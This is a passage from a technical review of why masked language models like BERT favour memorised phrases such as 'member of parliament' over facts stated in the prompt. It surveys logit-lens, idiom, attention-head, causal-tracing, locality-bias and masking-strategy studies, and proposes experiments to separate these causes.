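Counts cover the text that real models learned from, but they can be too low or too high. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that an exact search misses a copy of a sentence that differs only by a curly quotation mark or a line break, so the count is a minimum. Elazar and colleagues' small exact-match effects may be underestimates for this reason. Searches for pairs of names can overcount a fact, because two names can share a sentence that does not state the relation. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts such sentences as occurrences of the fact, and Kang and Choi count whole documents.

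Names are also hard to search for. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the American football team "the Bills" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also returns passages about the city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions of them, and trained 12 next-word models on the text. More than 97% of the passages their search returned were relevant, compared with as few as 27% for text searches.

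Random errors in the count of a suspected cause usually make its effect look smaller than it is, but errors in measuring a confounder leave some of the confounding in place, which can make the effect look larger.

Synthetic text avoids these problems, but it may be too simple to show what a model can learn from real language. Kassner and colleagues used corpora of three-part facts, with one rule per corpus and nothing else to learn from. When they added groups of similar subjects to the composition corpus, accuracy on unseen facts rose from almost zero to a peak of 76%. Real text is full of such groups, so BERT's failure on facts without them does not show that it would fail with ordinary sentences.

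A design between the two would edit real text and retrain the model on it. Elazar and colleagues mention that Wei and others did this in 2021 to study how word frequency affects grammatical agreement. For Ana's case, a researcher could train several small masked models on the same text, but swap "parliament" and "congress" after "member of" in a different share of sentences for each model. If the phrase causes the errors, they should change with the edited counts even though the statement about Ana stays the same.

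Gottesman and colleagues come closest to linking training counts with facts in context. They put a replacement fact in the prompt and checked whether their models' predictions changed to match. The more strongly a model associated two entities after training, the harder it was to change the fact this way, and success was related to how often the two occurred together in the training text. This fits the idea that a frequent association can override a stated fact. But the study tested next-word models, and it examined associations between a subject and an object, not between a phrase such as "member of" and the word that usually follows it.

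## What happens inside the network when a phrase is recalled

Counting words in the training text can show that a model's answers follow the counts, but not how the network produces an answer from a familiar phrase. To study this process, researchers examine the numbers the network computes between input and prediction, or change some of them and check whether the answer changes. The main study of memorised phrases includes BERT, but most work on facts in context uses next-word models.

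### Reading a prediction before the last layer

BERT-base processes text in 12 layers and BERT-large in 24. At each position in the text, the network keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward sublayer then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the network scores every token in its vocabulary against the hidden state at the blank.

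A technique from 2020, the logit lens, applies this scoring step to earlier layers too:

pₗ = softmax(E hₗ)

Here hₗ is the hidden state at the blank after layer l, E is a matrix with one row per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. These probabilities rank the whole vocabulary at every layer.

A word can lead this ranking and still have a tiny probability. Suppose one word scores higher than BERT's other 30,521 tokens, which all tie. Its probability is 0.5% if it leads by 5 points, 42% if it leads by 10, and 84% if it leads by 12.

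A token that the logit lens ranks first at layer 10 may lose its place later, and information that later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token (*PatchLens*, 2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the logit lens as correlational, so supporting a causal claim also requires changing the network.

### Idioms as a test of memorisation

In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) looked for phrases that a model could complete only from memory. They required that the last word be the only correct ending in any normal context and that it depend on the whole phrase. "Crying over spilt milk" meets both conditions, because someone who didn't know the idiom could just as well guess "water" or "wine", and neither "crying over" nor "over spilt" suggests "milk".

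They collected English idioms from four sources and removed three groups:

- Idioms of fewer than four words, because "break a" can end in "promise" or "window" as well as "leg".
- Idioms such as "go back to the drawing board", where at least three of four language models could predict the last word from a fragment.
- Idioms whose last word is close in meaning to an earlier one, as "dogs" is to "cats".

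After filtering, 814 idioms remained, fewer than half of the original collection. BERT received each one with its last word masked, as in "think outside the [MASK]." BERT-base completed 230 correctly, and BERT-large completed 305. GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, which predict the next word, completed 364 and 392.

Haviv and colleagues treated the idioms each model completed correctly as its memorised set, and compared them with the idioms it got wrong and with Wikipedia extracts of similar length.

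### First rank, then probability

In all four models, the memorised word climbed to the top of the ranking in the lower layers while its probability stayed close to zero. The probability then rose steeply in the upper layers, to more than 0.6 on average. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the word's rank improved until layer 20, where its probability was still below 0.1. The curves for both BERT models have the same two stages, though Haviv and colleagues don't give layer numbers for them. In the comparison sets, the stages were less distinct and the final probability was only about 0.2.

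Haviv and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve a memorised word and the later ones raise the model's confidence in it. Part of the contrast between their sets of examples comes from how they formed the sets. Models tend to be more confident when they are right, and the memorised set contains only right answers. An idiom also has a single correct ending, while a Wikipedia extract may have several reasonable ones.

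They also trained simple classifiers to tell the idioms a model had memorised from the ones it had missed. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Information given to the classifier | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at every layer | 84.2 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 84.0 |
| Rank at every layer | 73.3 | 64.5 | 63.2 | 59.5 |
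| Probability at the last layer only | 77.7 | 74.2 | 79.5 | 83.3 |
| Tokens only | 58.8 | 71.6 | 58.0 | 59.4 |

Adding information from the earlier layers to the final probability improves detection of memorised phrases by 6.5 points for BERT-base and 3.4 points for BERT-large. For BERT-large, a classifier given only the tokens does almost as well. The internal profile does carry some information about memorisation, but it is not a precise test for it.

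Individual words also vary a lot around these averages. In GPT-2 medium, the only model for which Haviv and colleagues report a breakdown, 55% of the memorised words ranked fairly high from the start, so the other 45% must account for most of the long average climb in rank.

### Disabling parts of the network

Haviv and colleagues tested which layers matter causally by disabling feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 medium while it completed 100 memorised idioms. They set to zero either the ten neurons that contributed most or all the others, in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. They did not repeat the test on BERT.

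Disabling all but the top ten neurons in the first layer changed every answer. The effect shrank quickly over the first ten layers. From layer 11 of 24 upwards, the memorised word nearly always remained the model's top prediction, although its probability dropped by up to 33%.

This result fits the idea of early retrieval, but Haviv and colleagues disabled neurons only for memorised idioms, with no control for comparison. Every later layer builds on the first, so damage there would probably change most predictions, memorised or not. The experiment therefore can't show that the early layers have a special role in recalling phrases. The location may also differ for other associations. When Zhang, Li and Wu reset parts of next-word models, they found the associations mainly in the middle layers.

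GPT-2 medium went through the same two stages when it correctly completed 786 stored facts from a harder subset of LAMA. The profile therefore doesn't distinguish memorised phrases from stored facts. The one clear difference was that the probability of the answer fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. Haviv and colleagues attribute the fall to prompts with several acceptable endings. For 82 of 100 prompts, they found more than one acceptable ending among the model's top five predictions.

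### Completing an idiom and understanding it

A model that completes a phrase from memory may not have learned what the phrase means. In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested the two abilities separately on idioms in six languages. They used recent next-word models and did not look inside them. An idiom counted as memorised if the model could supply its last word. The model then had to pick the idiom's meaning from five options correctly three times, with the options in a different order each time. Three independent guesses would all be right less than 1% of the time.

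The table gives the percentage of English idioms that each model understood by this measure.

| Model | Memorised idioms | Other idioms |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 86.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4o | 96.4 | 90.4 |

Recall and comprehension are correlated, but all four models understood most of the idioms they couldn't complete and misunderstood some that they could. The correlation need not be causal, since a model has more chances to learn both the wording and the meaning of a common idiom. Example sentences improved accuracy, so the models could use context to interpret even a fixed phrase.

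Aya-Expanse memorised 80% of the English idioms and GPT-4o 67%, although GPT-4o understood more of them. The two memorisation scores are not safely comparable because the tests differed. For Aya-Expanse, an idiom counted as memorised if the right word was among the model's top five candidates. For GPT-4o, it counted if the model produced the right word in at least one of five attempts.

### "Member of" as a hypothesis

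"Member of parliament" would not qualify for the idiom study because it has only three words and "member of" has many possible endings. Any account of how BERT processes it is therefore conjecture.

Suppose BERT reads "Ana represents a district of Ohio in Washington. Ana is a member of [MASK]". If "member of parliament" behaves like an idiom, "parliament" will become the top-ranked word in the lower layers and gain most of its probability in the upper ones. Haviv and colleagues suggest that early layers quickly promote words that complete common local patterns, such as two-word sequences, so "parliament" might already rank high early on.

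A researcher could follow the lead of "parliament" over "congress" from layer to layer:

leadₗ = log [ pₗ(parliament) / pₗ(congress) ] = (e₁ − e₂) · hₗ

Here e₁ and e₂ are the rows of E for the two words. The other tokens cancel out, so the lead depends only on the hidden state and these two rows.

She would plot this lead for the text about Ohio, for a matching text about Leeds and Westminster, and for the prompt alone. If the three curves coincide at every layer, they give no sign that the stated fact affected the choice at the blank. If the Ohio curve moves towards "congress" in the middle layers and returns to "parliament" near the end, the fact had an effect that later layers outweighed. The curves could distinguish these two failures, which probably need different remedies, whereas a behavioural test would record the same wrong answer in both cases.

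A dip in the middle layers could also have a more general cause. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states for a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shared many of its words but had a different meaning. The distractor was often closer to the original than the paraphrase was, throughout the network but less so in the later layers. Roughly 40 to 60% of the way through, the hidden states were poor indicators of both the exact words and the meaning. Rizwan and colleagues measured distances between sentences and did not test a BERT-type model, so their results apply only indirectly to Ana's case. But they give reason not to assume that early layers handle wording and later ones handle meaning.

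### When the prompt states a false capital

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied conflicts between a stored fact and a fact in context. Their prompts gave a false capital, such as London for Poland, in the format that Fouilhé and colleagues later adopted. Combining 248 countries with the wrong capitals, and including a few alternative names, gave 62,992 pairs. They tested models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families, all of which predict the next word.

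Yu and colleagues counted each name in the Pile, Pythia's training text. The more often a country appeared there, the more often the models gave its real capital. The models repeated the stated city less often when its name was common, such as "Beijing", than when it was rare, such as "Palikir", the capital of Micronesia. A simple preference for common words would have produced the opposite. Perhaps a well-known capital is so strongly associated with its own country that it fits badly with another, but the experiment didn't test this.

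Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the stored capital more often. The increase began with the most frequently mentioned countries and then spread to rarer ones.

To find the attention heads involved, Yu and colleagues applied the logit lens to one head at a time:

Δᵢ = (u_London − u_Warsaw) · zᵢ

Here zᵢ is what head i adds to the hidden state, and the two u terms are the lists of numbers the network uses to score each city. A positive value favours the stated capital, and a negative value favours the stored capital. The researchers chose one "memory head" and one "in-context head" from the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, then multiplied each head's output by different factors.

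Unmodified, Pythia-1.4b gave the stated capital for 26% of the prompts and the stored one for 43%. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 changed these figures to 86% and 4% and removed the effects of name frequency. The other changes had much smaller effects. Strengthening the in-context head added about 12 points to the share of stated capitals, and strengthening the memory head raised the share of stored capitals to only 50%.

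Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 reverses it, so the head makes the answer it used to promote less likely. The result shows that one head can control the answer, but not that the model would follow the prompt if the head were removed.

The memory head is also specialised, with weights that mostly promote words related to geography. When Yu and colleagues used the same settings on CounterFact, a collection of facts from many fields, both stated and stored answers became less common and invalid answers increased. The head is therefore not a general switch between memory and context.

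Other next-word models also seem to use largely separate parts to answer from a passage and to answer from memory. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) looked for circuits, small sets of connected components that account for most of a model's behaviour on a task. About ten attention heads accounted for much of the ability to answer from a passage, and they overlapped little with the main heads for answering from memory.

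Whether BERT has comparable heads needs testing. In a masked model, unlike a next-word model, the hidden state for "Poland" can contain information from later words. The capital-city prompts also set a stored fact against one stated in the prompt, and a conflict between a memorised phrase and a stated fact could involve different heads.

### Evidence from masked models

Two 2026 studies examined how masked diffusion language models recall stored facts. Both used causal tracing, which damages the input until the model loses the answer, then restores one internal state at a time to see how much of the answer returns:

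effect = (p_restored − p_damaged) / (p_intact − p_damaged)

If the right answer has a probability of 0.80 with the intact input, 0.05 after the damage and 0.35 after the repair, the repair recovers 0.30 of the 0.75 lost, so the effect is 0.4.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with two next-word models of matching size. In all four, recall depended mainly on the feed-forward sublayers of the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. This dependence was weaker and more spread out in the masked models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence.

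Guo, Mao and Guo (*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026) traced the process in more detail in LLaDA. At the subject's position, restoring attention in the first layer alone gave an effect of 0.24, restoring the feed-forward sublayers of the next eight layers gave 0.78, and restoring both gave 0.94. No single feed-forward sublayer contributed more than about 0.03, so no single layer holds the fact.

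Most of the first layer's contribution came from the wording of the relation. When Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens draw only on that wording, 84% of the attention effect remained. The network therefore mixes a phrase such as "was born in" into its representation of the subject before it looks up the fact. In a model like this, a stored fact and the wording used to ask for it may be hard to separate at any layer. This could help explain why masked models often recall a fact from one prompt but not another.

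The method can also give misleading locations. Guo and colleagues saw a second, later site when they restored ten layers at once, but it disappeared when they examined single layers. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that such results depend on the prompts, the type of damage and the measure.

The closest recent circuit study of BERT-like encoders is *Induction Meets Biology*, in which Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) examined two masked encoders that read proteins as sequences of amino acids. They masked one amino acid in a segment that occurs twice, so that the model could recover it from the other copy. Both models did so in at least 99% of cases when the copies were identical and about 79% when they differed slightly.

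In ESM-3, the protein model studied most closely, some early heads track positions relative to the blank. Heads in the middle layers then attend to the matching position in the other copy of the repeated sequence and copy its amino acid, and late feed-forward sublayers adjust the prediction. Masked training can thus produce circuits that copy from context. If BERT has similar heads, they could copy a stated answer or a misprime. No equivalent circuit study of a BERT-type text encoder seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

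### Why a component that changes the answer need not be a memory

If disabling a component changes an answer, the component matters for that prompt. It might store the answer, but it might also pass information along, detect grammar or keep the hidden state in a form that later layers can use.

Earlier researchers had looked for "knowledge neurons", a few feed-forward neurons with an especially large influence on the probability of a particular fact. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search in BERT on a point of grammar, the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" before a noun. They found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones, in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts.

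Suppressing the plural neuron made words such as "these" and "several" less likely, as expected if the neuron has a grammatical role. Its influence also followed co-occurrence, since suppressing it lowered the probability of "scattered", which is more common before plural nouns but also grammatical before singular ones ("scattered rioting").

Suppressing grammatical neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right and wrong form. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward sublayers store patterns of word use, not knowledge. That goes further than the grammar test can establish, since the same method might also find factual neurons. But a neuron that the search links to a fact could equally be part of a co-occurrence shortcut.

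Studies of next-word models disagree about how specialised their components are. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports three attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belong to the circuits for all six tasks tested, including addition and Boolean logic. In *Beyond Patching* (2026), restoring two heads improved factual recall and almost nothing else.

Changing a component can also affect prompts that merely look similar. Rizwan and colleagues edited a language model's weights to replace individual facts, then tested it on unrelated facts. The top answer changed for 57% of prompts worded like the edited prompt and 49% of prompts worded differently, so most of the damage did not depend on similar wording, although similar wording made it worse.

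To show that BERT has a dedicated memory for "member of parliament", a researcher would have to find a component whose removal makes BERT less likely to predict "parliament" after "member of", whoever the subject is. Removing it should not affect the prediction of "parliament" in sentences such as "The bill went before parliament", and should allow "congress" to become the top prediction when the text places the subject in Washington.

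## Experiments that vary how far the fact is from the blank

A network that can use a stated fact may still miss it because it is far from the blank. In "Ana was elected to the US Congress. Ana is a member of [MASK]", the phrase "member of" is right next to the blank, while "Congress" is the sixth word before it, so a bias towards nearby words would favour the phrase. Pandia and Ettinger's finding that models are sensitive to word position suggests such a bias, as does the strong dependence on close words that Li and colleagues measured. A more direct test keeps the information the same and changes only its distance from the blank.

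### How much distant text BERT uses

Lai, Lalwani and Zhang (2020), in *Context Analysis for Pre-trained Masked Language Models*, trained a model of BERT-base's size and analysed its predictions for ordinary words in about 12,900 sentences. The results are therefore not specifically about stored facts or facts in context. For each target word, they hid context words one at a time, starting with the one that mattered least, until the target's log-probability had fallen by 0.2, a drop of about 18% in its probability. They counted the words still visible as the ones the model had used.

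BERT used the words next to the blank about 90% of the time, and words more than 20 positions away about 65% of the time. A recurrent network with the same training used such distant words at most 10% of the time. BERT's locality bias is therefore mild within a sentence, at least by this generous definition of use. Lai and colleagues also hid words in order of importance, starting with the most important, until the prediction was no better than with the whole sentence hidden. These words were on average 6.3 positions from the blank, compared with 9.4 for all context words.

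Some judgements need less context. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) found that BERT effectively uses about five words on each side to infer what kind of thing a word refers to, such as whether "Apple" is an organisation. That window would include "member of" but just miss "Congress".

### Training with a changing masking rate

Masked diffusion language models read much longer inputs than these sentences, and their training seems better suited to using distant text. BERT's training selects 15% of the tokens every time. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, instead trained LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, at a rate that changes from one sample to the next:

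1. Draw a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1.
2. Hide each token with probability t.
3. Predict all the hidden tokens at once.
4. Divide the loss by t.

L = −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the hidden tokens i

Dividing by t compensates for the number of hidden tokens. A sample with t = 0.1 has about a ninth as many hidden tokens as one with t = 0.9, but each counts nine times as much. With this weighting, the average loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability that the model assigns to whole texts, so learning to fill blanks also teaches the model to generate text. BERT's loss, which uses a fixed masking rate, is not guaranteed to be such a bound.

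To answer a prompt, LLaDA adds a row of masks to the end of the prompt and predicts a token for each. It keeps some predictions, masks the rest again and repeats. When the masking rate falls from t to s, it masks a fraction s/t of its new predictions again. With four equal steps, it keeps a quarter of its new predictions, then a third, then half, then all, so each step fills in a quarter of the answer. One variant always keeps the predictions with the highest probability.

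Since this training often hides the neighbours of a blank, one might expect the model to learn to rely on distant words instead.

### Moving the relevant examples

Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Masks Can Be Distracting* by comparing two diffusion models with next-word models. They paired LLaDA with Llama 3 8B, which has a similar design, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, the model from which Dream's training started. Finding one planted sentence in a long text was too easy a test, because LLaDA already did it perfectly within its training length.

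Each of their prompts therefore contained 50 solved multiple-choice questions and one unsolved one. Ten of the solved questions followed a rule that the model had to infer, such as "choose the adjective". If options A to C were "knit", "quirky" and "persuade", the answer would be B. The other 40 followed an irrelevant rule about numbers, such as "choose the smallest". Pairing eight word rules with two number rules gave 16 tasks, each with 1,000 test questions. The team moved the ten relevant examples through the prompt as a block. This tests the use of information in context, although the information is a rule shown by examples rather than a stated fact.

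Both diffusion models were most accurate when the block came immediately before the question, and their accuracy fell steadily as the block moved away. Piskorz and colleagues plot these accuracies but don't list the values. Position also affected the next-word models, but such models often do well with information at the very start of the prompt too. Earlier researchers attributed that advantage to the rule that each word can draw only on the words before it, which diffusion models don't follow.

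Next, the team moved the unsolved question to other places in the prompt. Accuracy was again highest when the relevant examples were near the question, so the bias is towards the blank, not just the end of the input. Dream generally did better with the examples to the left of the blank, perhaps an effect of its next-word training.

The base version of a third diffusion model, LLaDA-MoE, was an exception and was almost equally accurate at every position. Its training had included inputs of up to 8,000 tokens, which may have helped, but the version trained to follow instructions did show the bias. In another test, where the models classified points from their coordinates, distance affected the diffusion models less than the next-word models. Masked diffusion training may therefore weaken locality bias, but it doesn't reliably remove it.

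Access to both sides of a blank also helps only when both sides contain something useful, and in the Ana example all the evidence is on the left. *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) compared small diffusion and next-word models with matching designs. The task was to find an earlier copy of a pattern and repeat the token that followed it. The diffusion model did better when it had text on both sides of the blank, but not when it had only the text on the left.

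Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from dividing the loss by t. This gives each hidden token more weight when few others are hidden, which is when the neighbouring tokens are usually enough to predict it. But the division only offsets the smaller number of hidden tokens in those samples, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Extra masks and the mask-agnostic loss

A diffusion model writes its output into a row of masks. Piskorz and colleagues found that adding more masks lowered accuracy, though they had expected it to lead the model to use distant text. They mixed the relevant and irrelevant examples at random, appended extra masks after the answer position and scored only the answer. LLaDA's accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points in the base version and 27 in the instruction-following version. Adding dots instead of masks lowered accuracy by only 3 and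 10 points, so repetition alone doesn't explain the loss. The two versions of Dream lost 6 and 8 points with about 20 extra masks.

Extra masks generally reduced LLaDA's accuracy more when the prompt contained more irrelevant examples, which suggests that the masks interfere with finding the useful ones. Extra masks also made accuracy more even across positions, but mainly by lowering it everywhere.

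Nie and colleagues reported that the number of masks hardly affects LLaDA's results. Their disagreement with Piskorz and colleagues may come from the number of steps. Piskorz and colleagues made LLaDA fill all the masks at once, and its accuracy recovered when they gave it 40 steps. Using that many steps is slow, however, and filling many masks at once is one of the main attractions of diffusion models.

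Their alternative is a mask-agnostic loss, which trains the model to make the same prediction however many masks follow the answer. It presents the same prompt and partly hidden answer twice, with different numbers of extra masks:

L_MA = α L_CE + β L_TV

L_CE is the usual prediction loss, L_TV measures the disagreement between the two sets of predictions, and α and β set their relative weights. In practice, L_TV adds up the absolute differences in probability. If options A, B and C have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 with a few masks but 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 with many, the sum is 0.4.

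Piskorz and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA with this loss for about 1,200 steps on general instructions and answers. The table shows the drop in accuracy from the best number of masks to the worst, as a percentage of the best accuracy, when the model filled the masks in a few steps.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, base | 15.5% | 7.9% |
| LLaDA, instruction-following | 27.5% | 17.0% |

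Fine-tuning with the prediction loss alone did not have a similar effect. Fine-tuning with the full loss also made both versions less sensitive to the position of the relevant examples, but slightly lowered the accuracy of the instruction-following version. It also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, although fine-tuning on such problems avoided this drop. Training therefore causes at least part of the locality bias in these models, and further training can reduce it.

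### Why distant words contribute little to training

In *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why masked diffusion models need about 16 times as much computation as next-word models to reach the same loss. They trace the problem to language itself, because the words that best predict a token are usually close to it.

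Their main experiment compares gradients, the adjustments that a training example would make to a network's weights. They took a diffusion model trained for a million steps on sequences of 128 tokens, hid one token and computed the gradient for predicting it. They then hid eight more tokens within a certain radius and computed the gradient again. They compared the two gradients using cosine similarity, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

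| Radius within which eight more tokens were hidden | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.108 |
| 8 | 0.463 |
| 16 | 0.685 |
| 32 | 0.839 |
| 128 | 0.935 |

Hiding the eight nearest tokens changed the gradient almost completely, while hiding eight tokens from anywhere in the sequence barely changed it. The training text probably exaggerates this contrast. It came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, whose sentences are in random order, so a distant token often belonged to an unrelated sentence. An average over ordinary text is also weak evidence about the rare blanks where a distant word determines the answer.

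Hong and colleagues argue that training on samples with very low or very high masking rates is wasteful. When every token is hidden, the model can do no better than predict words by how common they are, which it had learned to do within 10,000 steps. The loss on these samples stays high even though the model has nothing left to learn from them.

The samples are redundant when nearly every token is visible. The team compared the gradient from one copy of a text with 32 hidden tokens to the sum of the gradients from 32 copies with one hidden token each. The cosine similarity was 0.976, so the single copy would move the model's weights in nearly the same direction as the 32 copies combined.

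To fix this, they draw most masking rates from the middle of the range, using a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and stop dividing the loss by t. Training then reached the standard model's final loss 3.86 times as fast on the benchmark when they packed several sentences into each sequence, and 2.32 times as fast without packing. On web pages, with sequences of 1,024 tokens, it was 1.78 times as fast.

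The team also used the method to convert GPT-2 Large, which predicts the next word, into a diffusion model. The converted model scored 10.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from broad context, compared with 2.2% after standard conversion. It may be using distant text better, but scores on most other tests rose too, so it may simply have learned more.

### Distance and phrase in Ana's case

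The masking rate affects how often a model can learn to use a distant clue without help from a phrase. Suppose "parliament" is hidden in "member of parliament", and one word elsewhere in the text would reveal the answer. If the training program hides each word independently, the two cases receive the following shares of the training weight on that blank.

| Training | "Member of" fully visible | "Member of" at least partly hidden, clue visible |
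|---|---|---|
| BERT, 15% masking | 72% | 24% |
| Diffusion, all rates equally likely | 33% | 25% |
| Diffusion, bell curve around 50% | 24% | 36% |

Standard diffusion training breaks up the phrase much more often than BERT's training does, but it also hides the clue more often. As a result, the share of training examples in which the clue is visible but the full phrase is not hardly changes. Training with the bell curve raises that share by almost half. Hong and colleagues did not test whether this increase makes a model less likely to follow memorised phrases.

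A model can miss a distant fact even when no memorised phrase misleads it. In Piskorz and colleagues' main test, the answers were the letters A, B and C, and no familiar phrase favoured any of them, yet accuracy fell as the distance grew. Those distances ran to hundreds of words, though, while "Congress" is only six words from Ana's blank. Lai and colleagues' results suggest that BERT would usually make some use of a word that close, so locality bias alone is a weak explanation for the answer "parliament".

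A learned association can also override evidence very close to the blank. BERT-large completed "Platonism is not named after [MASK]" with "Plato", although "not" is the third word before the blank. "Plato" is associated here with the subject rather than with a phrase, so the example shows only that a word close to the blank won't necessarily influence the prediction.

### A two-by-two test

To tell the two causes apart, a researcher could independently vary the fact's distance from the blank and the phrase's frequency. The fact would again be that Ana represents a district of Ohio in Washington, with matching texts about Leeds and Westminster. In the near condition, the fact comes after 200 words of unrelated text and just before the sentence with the blank. In the far condition, the fact comes first and the unrelated text separates it from that sentence, so both inputs have the same length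 and contain the same words.

The frequent phrase would be "Ana is a member of [MASK]". The rare phrase would be one that seldom comes before either "parliament" or "congress" and favours neither, perhaps "Ana draws her salary from [MASK]".

Invented numbers show what to expect if the two causes are independent. As before, the frequent phrase favours "parliament" by 9 to 1 and the fact favours "congress" by 20 to 1, while the rare phrase favours neither word. The model raises the fact's evidence to the power 0.9 when the fact is near and 0.5 when it is far. The probabilities of "congress" against "parliament" are then:

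| | Near fact | Far fact |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent phrase | 62% | 33% |
| Rare phrase | 94% | 82% |

In this example, distance lowers the log odds of "congress" by 1.2 with either phrase, and the frequent phrase lowers them by 2.2 at either distance. The frequent phrase therefore doesn't reduce the model's use of distant text. The model's top answer is wrong only when the phrase is frequent and the fact is far away, because it takes both reductions to change the answer.

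The difference in log odds between the Ohio and Leeds texts is a better measure, because the phrase's default preference cancels out. If this difference shrinks with distance for both phrases, the model has a locality bias. If it is smaller with the frequent phrase even when the fact is near, the phrase reduces the fact's effect. If it is the same for both phrases but the answers differ, the model is using the fact and the phrase only adds its default preference.

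None of these studies ran such a test. Piskorz and colleagues varied distance but not phrase frequency. Misra and colleagues varied how strongly the sentence constrained the answer, but not how far away a stated fact was. Kassner and Schütze moved misprimes rather than facts. BERT would be a better first subject than LLaDA because its 512-token limit leaves enough room for the unrelated text and researchers can count phrases in its training data, whereas LLaDA's developers have not released its exact training data.

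## Changing which words are hidden during pretraining

BERT's random masking creates many blanks that a model can fill from the neighbouring words alone. One remedy is to change the masking strategy, the rule that decides which words the training program hides. Some strategies hide a familiar phrase as a unit, so the model can't use one part to guess the rest. Others hide words that carry facts. Researchers have judged both mainly by benchmark scores, which only indirectly show whether a model still relies on memorised phrases.

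### Whole words and random spans

Whole-word masking, which BERT's developers released in 2019, hides all the pieces of a split word such as "eigenvalue" together. Few words are split, so this affects few blanks in ordinary text. To make the effect easier to see, Levine and colleagues shrank the vocabulary, which splits more words into pieces. They tested BERT-base models on SQuAD 2.0, where a fine-tuned model marks the answer to a question in a passage or reports that there is none. They scored the models by F1, which measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones.

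| Vocabulary | Tokens per word | Random tokens hidden | Whole words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.08 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.06 | 72.8 | 77.6 |

With a smaller vocabulary, less text fits into the model's 512 tokens, but this affects both strategies. The gap between them still grows from 0.4 to 4.8 points as the vocabulary shrinks, which suggests that masking easily guessed parts of words makes training less effective.

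Whole-word masking remains in use. *Chinese ModernBERT with Whole-Word Masking* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined it with a masking rate that rises from 15% to 30% early in training and then falls back to 15%. However, whole-word masking does not ensure that a phrase such as "member of parliament" is hidden in full, because it treats each of the three words as a separate unit.

In *SpanBERT*, Joshi, Chen and colleagues (2019) hid runs of neighbouring words instead, so that a name such as "Denver Broncos" is more often hidden whole. Their training program draws a length between one and ten words, with short lengths more likely and an average of 3.8. It hides a run of that length starting at a random word, and repeats this until it has hidden 15% of the tokens. SpanBERT has a second training task, the span-boundary objective, in which the model predicts each hidden token from its position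 and the two visible tokens on either side of the run.

SpanBERT scored 88.7 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 83.3 for the original BERT-large. More than half of this gain came from changes unrelated to spans. Joshi and colleagues retrained BERT with better settings, without next-sentence prediction and on single long texts, and it reached 86.6. Masking spans and adding the boundary task together account for the remaining 2.1 points.

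They also compared five masking strategies without the boundary task, keeping everything else the same. TriviaQA is another set of questions about passages. Coreference means working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing.

| What the training program hides | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 83.8 | 76.3 | 77.7 |
| Whole words | 84.3 | 77.1 | 76.6 |
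| Named entities, half the time | 84.8 | 78.7 | 75.6 |
| Noun phrases, half the time | 85.0 | 77.7 | 76.7 |
| Random spans | 85.4 | 78.8 | 76.4 |

Hiding random spans did at least as well on the questions as hiding names or noun phrases, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on hiding meaningful phrases. The coreference results are relevant to the Ana example because a model can use the first sentence about her only if it links the two mentions of her name. Hiding random tokens gave the best coreference result without the boundary task, but span masking with that task did better.

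### PMI-Masking

A random span often covers only part of a phrase, together with unrelated words next to it. PMI-Masking instead takes its phrases from a list, which Levine and colleagues compiled by measuring how strongly words go together. PMI compares two words, so they needed a version for longer phrases. The direct extension compares the phrase's probability with the product of its words' probabilities:

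naive PMI(w₁ … wₙ) = log [ p(w₁ … wₙ) / (p(w₁) × … × p(wₙ)) ]

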